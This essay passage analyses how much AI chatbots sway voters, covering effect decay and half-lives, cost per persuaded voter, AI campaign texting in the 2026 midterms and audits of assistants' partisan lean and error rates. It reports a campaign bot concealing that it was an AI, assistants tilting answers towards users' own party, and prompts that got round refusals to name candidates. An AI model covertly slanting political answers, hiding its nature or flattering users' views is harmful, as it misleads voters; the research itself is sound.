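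| Support for lower college fees, percentage points | 15.5 | 6.9 | 45% |
| Support for government help with college costs, percentage points | 9.7 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Support for the same college benefits as citizens, percentage points | 12.0 | 5.4 | 45% |

The paper's main text reports that the effect on support for lower fees fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, which would put retention at 38%. Those round numbers are closer to the average of the three support figures (12.4 falling to 5.3) than to the figures for the fees statement alone. A reader could therefore quote retention of anywhere from 37% to 57% for the same conversations.

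Some of this variation is chance, but the two kinds of measure can also differ because one tracks how far people move on the scale and the other counts how many are supporters. Suppose a chatbot moves 20 people who mildly oppose a policy from 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, where 4 counts as support. Five weeks later, they have all slipped back to 3, which is neutral. They have kept half their shift, but none of them are still supporters. If they had started at 3, risen to 5 and slipped back to 4, they would also have kept half their shift, but all 20 would still be supporters.

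A vote is also all or nothing, so retention for the vote formula should come from a question about voting. Without such a figure, the 37% to 45% for changes in support is probably a better guide than the 57%. Combining an e measured in percentage points with an r measured on an agreement scale would be a mistake, and it is easy to make when a paper's abstract gives only one figure for each.

### Advertisements, conspiracy theories and moral views

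Political scientists have studied the same problem in television advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber et al., 2011) and *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill et al., 2013) both found that the effect of advertisements on voters decays rapidly. Zaller's account of survey answers would predict this decay, because newer considerations crowd out the advertisement.

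The teacher's video had a lasting effect without any conversation, so conversation may not be what makes some persuasion last longer than advertisements do. The video differed in length from a typical advertisement, and researchers told participants to pay attention. Participants also answered questions about policy, whereas television campaigns mostly try to change how people feel about candidates, whom they will hear about again the next day. Any of these differences could explain why the video's effect lasted.

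Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported much better retention in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the reduction was still there two months later. Such a belief may rest on a few factual claims, so someone who learns that one of them is false can drop the belief even if they later forget the conversation. A changed preference between candidates has to survive weeks of news and argument. Retention figures from conspiracy research are therefore probably too high to use for votes.

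Several experiments from 2026 also found effects that lasted about two weeks, on subjects further from politics:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured people's willingness to admit that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was practically the same as the immediate one. But the confidence interval for the change would allow a loss of about half.
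- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used one model that argued for following moral rules and another that argued for judging actions by their consequences. After two weeks the first model's effect had faded somewhat but remained above the starting level, while the second's showed no significant decline. With only about 60 people in each group, this is weak evidence that one kind of moral view lasts longer than the other.
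- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had follow-up answers from 47 people, with an average age of 22.6, after 14 to 16 days. The paper itself calls for studies lasting months or years.

These results conflict less with the political ones than their titles might suggest. An effect that halves every three weeks would still be at 63% of its original size after two weeks, and a small experiment could easily fail to detect the loss.

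### Half-lives

Studies that follow people for different lengths of time are easier to compare if one assumes that an effect loses the same proportion of its size every day, as a radioactive substance does. This is exponential decay. The half-life is the time it takes to lose half of what is there:

**half-life = days elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ retention)**

For 36% after 30 days, that gives 30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.022, or about 20 days. The other results convert in the same way:

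| Retention | Days elapsed | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| One third (American candidates) | 30 | 19 days |
| 36% (ten policy issues, 2025) | 30 | 20 days |
| 42% (wider set of issues, 2025) | 30 | 24 days |
| 45% (support for lower college fees) | 35 | 30 days |
| 57% (immigration, five-point scale) | 35 | 43 days |
| 14% (ten policy issues, 2026) | about 300 | 106 days |

The last half-life is about five times as long as those from the 2025 British experiments. If all the effects faded exponentially at roughly the same rate, it would be similar to the others, so the difference suggests that decay is fast at first and slows later.

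### Why two measurements can't fix the curve

An immediate effect and one follow-up give two points, and many different curves pass through any two points. A slightly more general formula allows part of the effect to last:

**effect after t days = immediate effect × [L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)]**

Here L is the share of the effect that never fades and h is the half-life of the rest. Suppose a follow-up finds 40% retention after 30 days. Steady decay to zero fits that result if h is about 23 days. So does a quick drop, in which 60% of the effect disappears within a few days and the remaining 40% is permanent. A slower decline to a permanent 14% also fits if h is about 17 days.

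| Curve | After 1 week | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | 81% | 40% | 6% | 0% |
| Quick drop to a lasting 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Slow fall to a lasting 14% | 79% | 40% | 16% | 14% |

The 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues helps to choose between these patterns. Their initial effect was 12.9 points. After ten months, steady decay with a half-life of 23 days would have left about a thousandth of a point, and a lasting 40% would have left 5.2 points. They measured 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, which fits neither. A slow fall to 14% does match, but only because the 14% came from the same data.

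This comparison takes the middle of the curve from one set of experiments and the end from another, with newer models. Some participants also came back after only five months. Steady decay with Chen and colleagues' longer half-life of 43 days would leave 9% of the shift after five months and 1% after ten, so it is harder to rule out. The part that lasts may not be permanent either. If some people forget within days and others over years, the average will fall quickly and then flatten out without anyone keeping a fixed part of the shift.

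A better experiment would randomly assign each participant to a single follow-up after a day, a week, a month or three months, since repeating the question might itself make an opinion last longer. Suppose the immediate effect is 10 scale points and later answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions. At one week, steady decay and the quick drop differ by 4 points, and telling them apart with 80% probability takes about 380 people in each of the treated and control groups. At three months, steady decay and the slow fall differ by only 1 point, so telling them apart takes about 6,300 people in each group.

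The one-week survey would also show how much of the loss is forgetting. Some people may agree with a chatbot out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers want, and return to their real opinion as soon as they close the page. The vote formula already removes this part of the effect through the field discount f, and a low r would remove it again. Chen and colleagues' expert survey on the field discount has a similar overlap. It asked about a video's effect one day after viewing, so the experts' answers already include the first day's decay.

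A shift that remains after ten months is much less likely to be due to politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their own results, and it seems right, since few people would remember which side a stranger in a survey had argued for that long ago.

### A week before the vote, or three months

The earlier example of a campaign chatbot reached 500 votes after the field discount and assumed that 40% of them would last until polling day. That 40% was a single number with no date attached. With the three curves, the date matters a great deal:

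| Curve | Votes left if the conversations take place a week before | Votes left if they take place three months before |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | 404 | 32 |
| Quick drop to a lasting 40% | 200 | 200 |
| Slow fall to a lasting 14% | 395 | 82 |

A week before the vote, the uncertainty about the curve changes the answer by a factor of two; three months before, by a factor of six. An evaluator with only a one-month follow-up should therefore be much more cautious about predicting the effect of a long, slow influence campaign than of a burst in the final days.

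A campaign that expected the shift to fade slowly would do best to hold its conversations late. It could pay almost five times as much for each one in the last week before the election as it would three months earlier and still come out about even. Chen and colleagues do note that advertising prices tend to rise as a major election approaches. If the shift dropped quickly, waiting would have no such advantage, and the campaign might as well start when advertising is cheap.

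Conversations late in a campaign also leave opponents, journalists and the company running the model less time to notice and respond. The risk from a one-off deception just before polling day depends very little on how long the shift lasts.

Fading matters even less if people act at once. If someone fills in a postal ballot the same evening, the effect has no time to wear off, so r is close to 1. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations and asked again. They no longer detected any effect of Claude or the canvassers on how much people gave. The charity still keeps the first donation, just as a candidate keeps a vote from someone who later has doubts.

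### Repeated conversations

All these retention figures for political opinion come from a single treatment, or one conversation per issue. A person who uses a slanted assistant may discuss politics with it every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repetition as an open question.

The total effect of repeated conversations depends heavily on whether their effects add up. Suppose effects decay steadily with a half-life of 23 days, so that 81% of a shift remains after a week. If every weekly conversation adds its full effect to what is left of the earlier ones, the total climbs towards 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about five times the effect of one conversation. If each conversation only restores the original shift, the total stays between 81% and 100% of that shift. Even then, r for a weekly user would be between 0.8 and 1 on any polling day, so forgetting would make little difference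 in the vote formula.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a personal relationship with them. But in the quiz with prizes, Claude's lead shrank, apparently as people noticed its bad advice. An assistant that slanted only its political answers and was right about everything else would give users much less reason for suspicion.

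*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) had people judge whether information was true or false over four weeks, with and without help from an AI. Their accuracy at judging new items alone after using the AI declined from week to week. This concerns a skill rather than an opinion, but it shows that the benefit of repeated AI conversations doesn't simply accumulate.

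*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to the right design. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with the same model over four weeks, and the dataset records how persuasive each session was. But the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four models, not to different numbers of conversations, so the data can't separate the effect of repetition from that of time passing.

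To estimate r for a slanted assistant, researchers would need to randomly assign people to have one, four or twelve conversations about the same election, with an active control group that talks to the assistant equally often about something else. Everyone should have their last conversation on the same date and take a survey a month later. If twelve conversations left the same effect as one, the single-conversation figures would also apply to the assistant, provided the same amount of time passed between its users' last political conversation and the vote.

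## Estimating how many voters a campaign can bring into a conversation

Paid participants in the experiments so far almost always talked to their assigned chatbot, but a campaign has to get strangers to start talking, and most of them won't. In February 2025, Chen and colleagues bought ordinary advertisements on Meta inviting people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message.

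That is a conversation rate of 0.4%, compared with nearly 100% in a paid survey. In the vote formula, this difference alone cuts the result by a factor of about 260. A more persuasive model can't make up for it, because chatbots already raise support for some policies by about 20 percentage points, and even one that converted everybody it talked to would have only five times the effect.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about messages of all kinds. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

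Studies that pay participants also overstate how much people say when they have no particular reason to talk. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second Meta advertisement that offered $1 for a conversation. It brought in 248 people, but in 59% of the conversations the person typed nothing, so the median conversation was just the chatbot's opening line, which contained no argument. The team also compared transcripts and found that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those from Prolific.

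### From advertising money to a cost per vote

Chen and colleagues used these trials to compare the cost of persuading someone by chatbot with the cost of doing it by video advertisement. The calculation has the same form for every route:

**cost per vote = cost per contact ÷ (lasting survey effect × field discount)**

A contact is one conversation or one viewing of the video. They used 5 percentage points for the lasting effect, their rounded figure for how much either treatment still raised support for lower college fees after five weeks. A "vote" in their estimate is therefore one extra supporter of that policy.

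The Meta advertisements that offered participants no payment cost $199.74, or $3.63 for each of the 55 conversations. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. If the effect is 5 percentage points, gaining one lasting supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

For the paid version, the team spent $96.35 on advertising and $168 on gift cards, and 102 people typed at least one message. That is $2.64 a conversation and $53 a vote. Only 73 people typed a second message. Counting only them raises the cost to about $73 a vote, and would presumably raise the unpaid version's figure too. This stricter count is closer to what the survey experiment tested, because participants there typed a median of four messages.

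A conversation on Prolific costs about $2.39, which works out to $48 a vote. Both figures include the participant's payment, Prolific's fees and the cost of running the model.

For the video, campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that YouTube ads viewers can't skip had cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, which isn't how people watch YouTube. The researchers therefore assumed that only 1% of the survey effect would appear in a real campaign. That reduces the lasting effect to 0.05 percentage points, so gaining one supporter takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

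The last column of the table shows the results if both methods keep 14% of their survey effect, which is the median estimate from the experts the team consulted about the video.

| Route | Cost per contact | Cost per vote as published | Cost per vote if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
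| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |

Winning a vote for a presidential candidate would cost more than winning support for a policy. The American election experiment implied that a thousand conversations would leave three to seven extra votes after a month. At $3.68 a conversation, each vote would cost roughly $500 to $1,200, even if the effect were as large in the field as in the experiment. Advertisements also change opinions of well-known candidates less than opinions on college fees, so the cost would rise for both methods.

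### How one expert's answer decides the comparison

The 1% comes from a survey of academics and campaign practitioners who know how survey experiments compare with real campaigns. Chen and colleagues invited 17 experts, and 12 answered. They told the experts that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing. They asked what percentage of that effect would remain one day after viewing if a real campaign showed the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

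The team used the lowest answer, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts are overconfident about what persuades, but made no deduction for the chatbot. They call the calculation a bounding exercise, and it works reasonably well as one because it shows how the chatbot compares under assumptions that favour it. But the paper's abstract gives the $48 to $74 and $100 figures without mentioning that the team cut one method's effect by 99% and did not reduce the other's. A reader would naturally assume that both estimates were made on the same basis.

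If 14% of the video's effect lasts, as the median expert estimate suggests, the lasting effect is 0.7 percentage points and each vote costs about $7. The chatbot then costs more per vote even if its full survey effect lasts. At the published prices, a chatbot that keeps its full effect and reaches voters through the unpaid Meta route is cheaper per vote than the video only if less than about 1.4% of the video's effect lasts.

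If both methods have the same field discount, its size doesn't affect which one persuades voters more cheaply. A Meta conversation costs about 74 times as much as a view of the video, so it would have to be about 74 times as persuasive to be as cost-effective. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in August 2025, the chatbots raised support for lower college fees about one and a half times as much as a campaign video did, which is far too little to make up for the difference in price.

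The chatbot's effect may need a smaller deduction than the video's, because someone typing replies must be paying at least some attention, whereas a YouTube viewer may just be waiting for the advertisement to end. The experts weren't asked about chatbots, so applying their 14% figure to one is a guess. If the chatbot on the unpaid Meta route kept half its effect, a vote would cost $147, still about 20 times the price by video. The table's $341 for Prolific is probably too high, because the experiment took place there and a campaign that paid Prolific users to chat would be repeating it almost exactly.

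The prices aren't on the same basis either. The $50 per thousand views is an election-season price, while the Meta trials took place in February and March of a year without a federal election. In Google's data, these YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices the video costs $5 to $16 a vote, even if it keeps just 1% of its effect. Both choices favour the chatbot, and reversing either one makes the video much cheaper.

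The 14% is a rough figure, taken from the middle of a dozen guesses, and it overlaps with forgetting, as noted earlier. Correcting for the overlap would make both methods somewhat cheaper but barely change the ratio of their costs.

### How far each route can go

A cheap method may still be of little use if it can't reach enough people. Chen and colleagues put the number of active Prolific users in the United States at about 110,000. Under the paper's assumptions, talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes and cost about $260,000. Those votes would be spread over the whole country, but a campaign usually needs them in a few states or districts.

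Meta has a far larger audience but a much lower conversation rate. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people and produced the 73 conversations with at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing it to 130 million people, about half of all American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, this would cost about $4.2 million. If the chatbot kept 14% of its survey effect, the number of votes would fall to about 8,000.

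The team thinks 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university ran the advertisement and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors. The calculation also assumes that the last people reached out of the 130 million would be as willing to chat as the first 8,000. Advertising systems generally try to find the people most likely to respond first, so the rate would probably drop as the campaign grew.

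A month of YouTube advertising, by comparison, would reach an estimated 42 million people. That would gain 21,000 votes if the video kept 1% of its effect, and 294,000 if it kept 14%.

Suppose a campaign shows the $1 offer to all 5 million adults in one closely contested state. At the trial's rate, about 44,000 of them would type at least two messages. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain 2,200 supporters, or about 310 after the discount to 14%. That could decide a very close race but would not change the result of most elections.

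### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns were already trying conversational AI in the 2024 presidential election. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment ahead of 2024* (Swenson, 2023) describes Ashley, a chatbot that telephoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. In a test, Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation moved to other subjects. Soon afterwards, somebody used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire residents to skip their primary, and the Federal Communications Commission responded by making AI-generated voice calls illegal.

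By 2026 some campaigns were using AI to hold text conversations with voters. A human almost always writes and sends the opening text, according to a Republican strategist in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, a company that sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached roughly half that number by July.

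The table compares the Meta trials with the figures that the campaigns and firms have released. No one has independently checked the texting figures.

| Campaign or trial | People or messages | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid, 2025 | 14,523 accounts | 55 | 0.4% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1, 2025 | 8,253 people | 102 | 1.2% |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race, April 2026 | 1.1 million people | over 10,000 replies | 0.9% |
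| Vector Political, 2026 midterms | over 3 million messages | over 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Ace Parsi for Congress, 2026 midterms | 23,000 messages | about 400 | 1.7% |

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives the figures for Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, and Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm. For a campaign that approaches strangers, a conversation rate of around 1% looks like a sensible starting value. Texting may not cost much more than Meta. If a text cost 3 cents, each conversation would cost about $2.60 at Vector's rate.

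But the rates don't all measure the same thing. Vector's rate is per message, so if it texted each voter three times, about 3.5% of voters would have had a conversation. The Wisconsin figure counts replies, some of which may have been a single hostile word.

Vector's earlier figures show how much the rate depends on how it is defined. In July the firm told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts. It also said it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 per 100 messages. Both statements can be true if the firm sends several messages to each person, or if many responses are requests to stop and don't count as conversations. An evaluator who used 5% to 10% as the conversation rate could overestimate the campaign's votes by a factor of five or more.

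Only a minority of these conversations resemble the ones in the experiments. Vector says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. If that applies to its 35,000 conversations, between 3,500 and 7,000 people stayed that long, or about one or two for every thousand messages sent. An hour of texting may also contain much less argument than nine minutes in front of a chat window, because either side can take a while to answer.

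Vector trains its AI in deep canvassing, a listening technique that did worse in the British experiments than simply telling the AI to persuade. The head of Convos says the era of the long political text is over. Since the AI's advantage seems to depend on how much it writes, e is probably smaller by text message than in a survey.

In the Wisconsin race, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group targeted voters identified as undecided. If all 10,000 replies had turned into real conversations that raised Taylor's support by 7 percentage points, she would have gained 700 votes, before any field discount or forgetting. Seven points is the top of the range estimated earlier from the Canadian and Polish elections. Taylor won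 easily, so the AI almost certainly didn't decide the race.

Volunteers and canvassers can also hold this many conversations. In the 2025 race for the same court, Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) claimed more than 25,605 individual conversations by phone and on doorsteps, over twice the number of replies to the AI a year later. The AI probably needs far less labour, but it hasn't yet let campaigns talk to a public they couldn't reach before.

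### What voters learn about the AI, and what campaigns learn about them

Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. The opening message in Wisconsin described the sender as a virtual assistant, and Parsi says his campaign tells people at the start of each conversation. In a demonstration for CBS News, Convos' AI opened with "I'm an Agent from the Trump 2024 team" and called itself a digital assistant only when the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker.

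About 30 states have laws on deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) in campaign advertisements, and some of those laws don't require a disclaimer. The laws aren't aimed at chatbots that send honest-looking text.

Disclosure made no measurable difference to opinions in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, but their participants had already agreed to take part. In a text campaign, it could also change how many people reply. Parsi's 1.7% is higher than Vector's average, which suggests that disclosure doesn't drive everyone away, though one small campaign is weak evidence. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly varying whether the opening message includes the disclosure and counting the replies.

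The campaign may also value what it learns from a conversation more than any change of opinion. Convos scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Parsi's team receives every transcript, and he phoned many of the voters who disagreed with him most. Most campaigns would probably instead use the scores to find sympathetic people who need a reminder to vote, in which case the AI could help win votes without persuading anybody.

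### Evidence from the field

There seems to be no published randomised trial of AI texting, and the firms' figures describe conversations rather than votes. Post-election coverage doesn't show whether AI texting changes votes either. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), from late November, reports that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, over 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists concluded that these advertisements hadn't moved voters much. This is their opinion rather than a measurement, and a candidate who lost might have lost by more without the advertisements. It also concerns AI-made video, which doesn't require voters to reply, as a text conversation does.

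Ordinary text messages provide a better baseline. According to Northeastern Global News' *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*, texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points compared with a control group that received none. This average covers everyone who was sent a text, including people who never read it. At that rate, texting a million people would add 2,500 voters.

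At Vector's rate, one text to each of those million people would also start about 12,000 AI conversations. Each conversation would have to raise turnout by 21 percentage points for them to add as many voters as the text itself, about 2,500. In the American election experiment, the AI raised supporters' stated chance of voting by about 2 points, which would add 240 voters. The text might therefore add ten times as many voters as the conversations. This ratio is rough, because a text inviting questions about a candidate may raise turnout less than a reminder to vote, but the AI would need a very large effect for the conversations to add more voters than the text.

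Researchers could measure that effect by sending ordinary texts to one random group and texts with an AI ready to answer to another, then comparing turnout records, but they would need a very large sample. If 1.2% of people have a conversation and each conversation raises turnout by 5 percentage points, turnout in the two groups would differ by only 0.06 points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take more than 10 million people in each group.

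Randomising people after they reply would be far more efficient. Half would talk to the AI persuader, and the other half would get a short scripted answer. The comparison would cover only people who respond to a campaign in ordinary life, so the researchers wouldn't need experts to guess the field discount. Detecting a 5-point increase in turnout would take only about 1,500 people per group, as calculated earlier. With 35,000 conversations, the number Vector says it held in 2026, researchers could detect an increase of about 1.5 points.

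## Estimating the effect of assistants that voters already consult

A campaign that texts or advertises to strangers starts a conversation with about 1% of the people it approaches. But voters start conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok themselves. For these assistants, c is the share of voters who consult one about the election, and e is the change in their votes compared with how they would have voted after using a search engine, a newspaper or nothing. Survey estimates of c range from 3% to 40%. There are far fewer estimates of e, because most experiments have tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and everyday assistants usually have no such instruction.

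### How many voters ask

The low figures come from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October. It found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (11% of people under 50 and 4% of older people). Of these users, 76% looked up where candidates stood, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. About 3% of all adults were therefore asking a chatbot for voting suggestions.

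Other surveys give higher numbers. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in May, 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (NPR, 2026) cites a September survey which found that about one voter in five consulted chatbots for election news and voting. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) cites a survey that put use of AI for election information at 40% of adults. Plans overstate what people do, and registered voters probably follow politics more closely than other adults. Pew's 8% is a sensible starting value for c, but it may be low because Pew's survey ended two weeks before the vote.

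Anthropic examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September and found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). The share rose to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). These are shares of conversations, so they can't be turned into a value of c, but they suggest that many voters consult an assistant just before voting, when an effect has almost no time to fade.

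In a Yale University study in October, 36% of about 2,500 participants in 35 states with Senate races asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini for help choosing a candidate, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. This result looks more alarming than Pew's, but everyone in the study already used a chatbot at least once a week, and taking part presumably gave them a reason to ask about the election. Pew's sample included people who never use chatbots, and its survey asked what people were doing of their own accord.

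Applying the 36% to all voters would give a large overestimate. Multiplying it by Pew's 8% assumes that Yale's participants behaved like the people who had sought out election information unprompted. Pew's follow-up question gives the 3% without that assumption.

### How readily an assistant names a candidate

The Yale participants talked with the assistants as they normally would. The Princeton researchers instead had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races install a browser extension, which sent ChatGPT scripted questions from their own accounts just before the election. A typical question stated the user's main concern, such as the cost of living, and asked who to vote for. A week after the vote, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users, this time asking ChatGPT who the users should have voted for. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes)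 tell you who you should have* (2026) describes the results.

| Study | What the assistant was told | How often it recommended a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Yale | nothing about the user's views | Grok 14%; the others rarely |
| Yale | the user's views | ChatGPT 79%, Claude 40%, Grok and Gemini in between |
| Princeton, before the election | one priority, in a single question | ChatGPT 2 of 576 answers (0.3%) |
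| Princeton, after the election | one priority, in a single question | ChatGPT 34 of 616 answers (5.5%) |

ChatGPT's 79% and 0.3% can both be right, because in the Yale study it could ask further questions, learn more about the person and adjust its answers, whereas the Princeton extension asked one question and recorded the reply. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a small test in which reporters saw the same pattern. Five assistants at first declined to recommend anyone, but four of them supplied a list when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick one matching their politics.

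A test that stops at the first refusal will therefore miss most recommendations. But a recommendation based on the user's own views doesn't necessarily change a vote. If a voter says she cares most about abortion rights and Claude lists the candidates who support them, she might well have chosen the same candidates after reading a newspaper. The Yale study didn't establish whether the recommendations were accurate, politically biased or effective.

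### Influence without an argument

An assistant that never recommends a candidate can still affect a voter's choice through the facts it selects. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, examined what OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models searched for before answering questions about nearly 500 races. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, ChatGPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Even if both answers were accurate, a voter who asked ChatGPT would compare the candidates on abortion, while one who asked Grok would compare them on crime.

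Omission can be hard to avoid. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter interviewed by NPR, asked ChatGPT about immigration in his state's Senate race. It listed several positions held by the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but gave none for her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, with the explanation that she had published less on the subject. Guessing at her views would have been worse. Still, voters learn more about a well-documented candidate this way, which may help or hurt that candidate depending on what they think of the candidate's record.

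The order of an answer matters to people who stop reading early. A table that starts with the cost of living and ends with abortion gives them a different comparison from the same table in reverse order. In a longer conversation, the assistant's questions have a similar effect. If it asks a voter about taxes, she will describe her views on taxes, and its recommendation will rest on those views.

Assistants also tend to agree with their users. Princeton tested this by asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Since ChatGPT never gives quite the same answer twice, the team subtracted ordinary variation:

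**memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting**

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The sources and tone hardly differed, so Princeton CITP attributes the change to emphasis. In an extreme case, a Michigan Democrat concerned about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote Democratic with memory on.

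If this kind of agreement means that Democrats hear slightly more in favour of Democrats and Republicans slightly more in favour of Republicans, the two effects largely cancel in the vote count. The agreement might still make people more certain or more likely to vote, and it would favour one party if that party's supporters used the assistant more. The September survey that NPR cites found similar rates of use among Democratic and Republican voters.

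### Slant, lean and error

A slant in an assistant's answers is deliberate if someone who controls the assistant's instructions, training or sources means to favour one side, and accidental if nobody chose it. An assistant can also give false or outdated answers, such as a wrong registration deadline, which may not favour any side.

An outsider can't establish intent from the answers alone, and would also need the hidden instructions, the training records and a log of who changed them. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that some chatbots, including Grok, have explicitly sought to reflect their owners' views. A secret slant would be harder to find, especially if it appeared only for some users. An auditor could ask the same questions from accounts in close and safe states, before and after each update, and look for a tilt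 that appears suddenly or only in close states. The auditor should also use real people's accounts, as Princeton did, because a new account has no history that an assistant could use to identify an undecided voter.

Some slants come from people with no control over the assistant. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat. A candidate may also benefit without trying to. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test of the Georgia Senate race in which Jon Ossoff's clear, well-annotated issue pages earned him more citations than his Republican opponent received.

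To find an accidental lean, researchers can ask matching questions about both candidates across many races and have the answers scored by raters who don't know which assistant wrote them. Forcing the model to choose a candidate is simpler, but the results are easy to misread. When Convovo told models to name one candidate without hedging, Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. But a model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would pick Democrats 100% of the time, so these figures show the direction of a lean but very little about its size.

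OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer API, and that ChatGPT itself declines such requests. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok did decline the direct question, but Parikh says simple prompts avoided the refusals and produced largely the same choices. If the two assistants lean in opposite directions, their effects on an election would partly cancel, depending on how many voters use each one for politics.

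Any such measurement goes out of date quickly. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits models associated with candidates shifted over time in answers from 2024. ChatGPT cited the official information source OpenAI had built into it in 78% of its answers to Princeton's voting-advice questions before the 2026 midterms, and in none of them a week after the vote.

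### How often the answers are wrong

Errors are easier to test for, because officials publish the correct deadlines and polling hours, but the published error rates range from 5% to 36%. NPR gives October 2026 results for seven chatbots tested by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) gives figures for the Brennan Center, a policy institute, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test by Forum AI.

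| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | a clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, how to vote | anything outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| IFPG, how to vote | an error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Brennan Center | at least one factual error | 32.5% |
| Forum AI, election questions | at least one factual error | nearly 36% |

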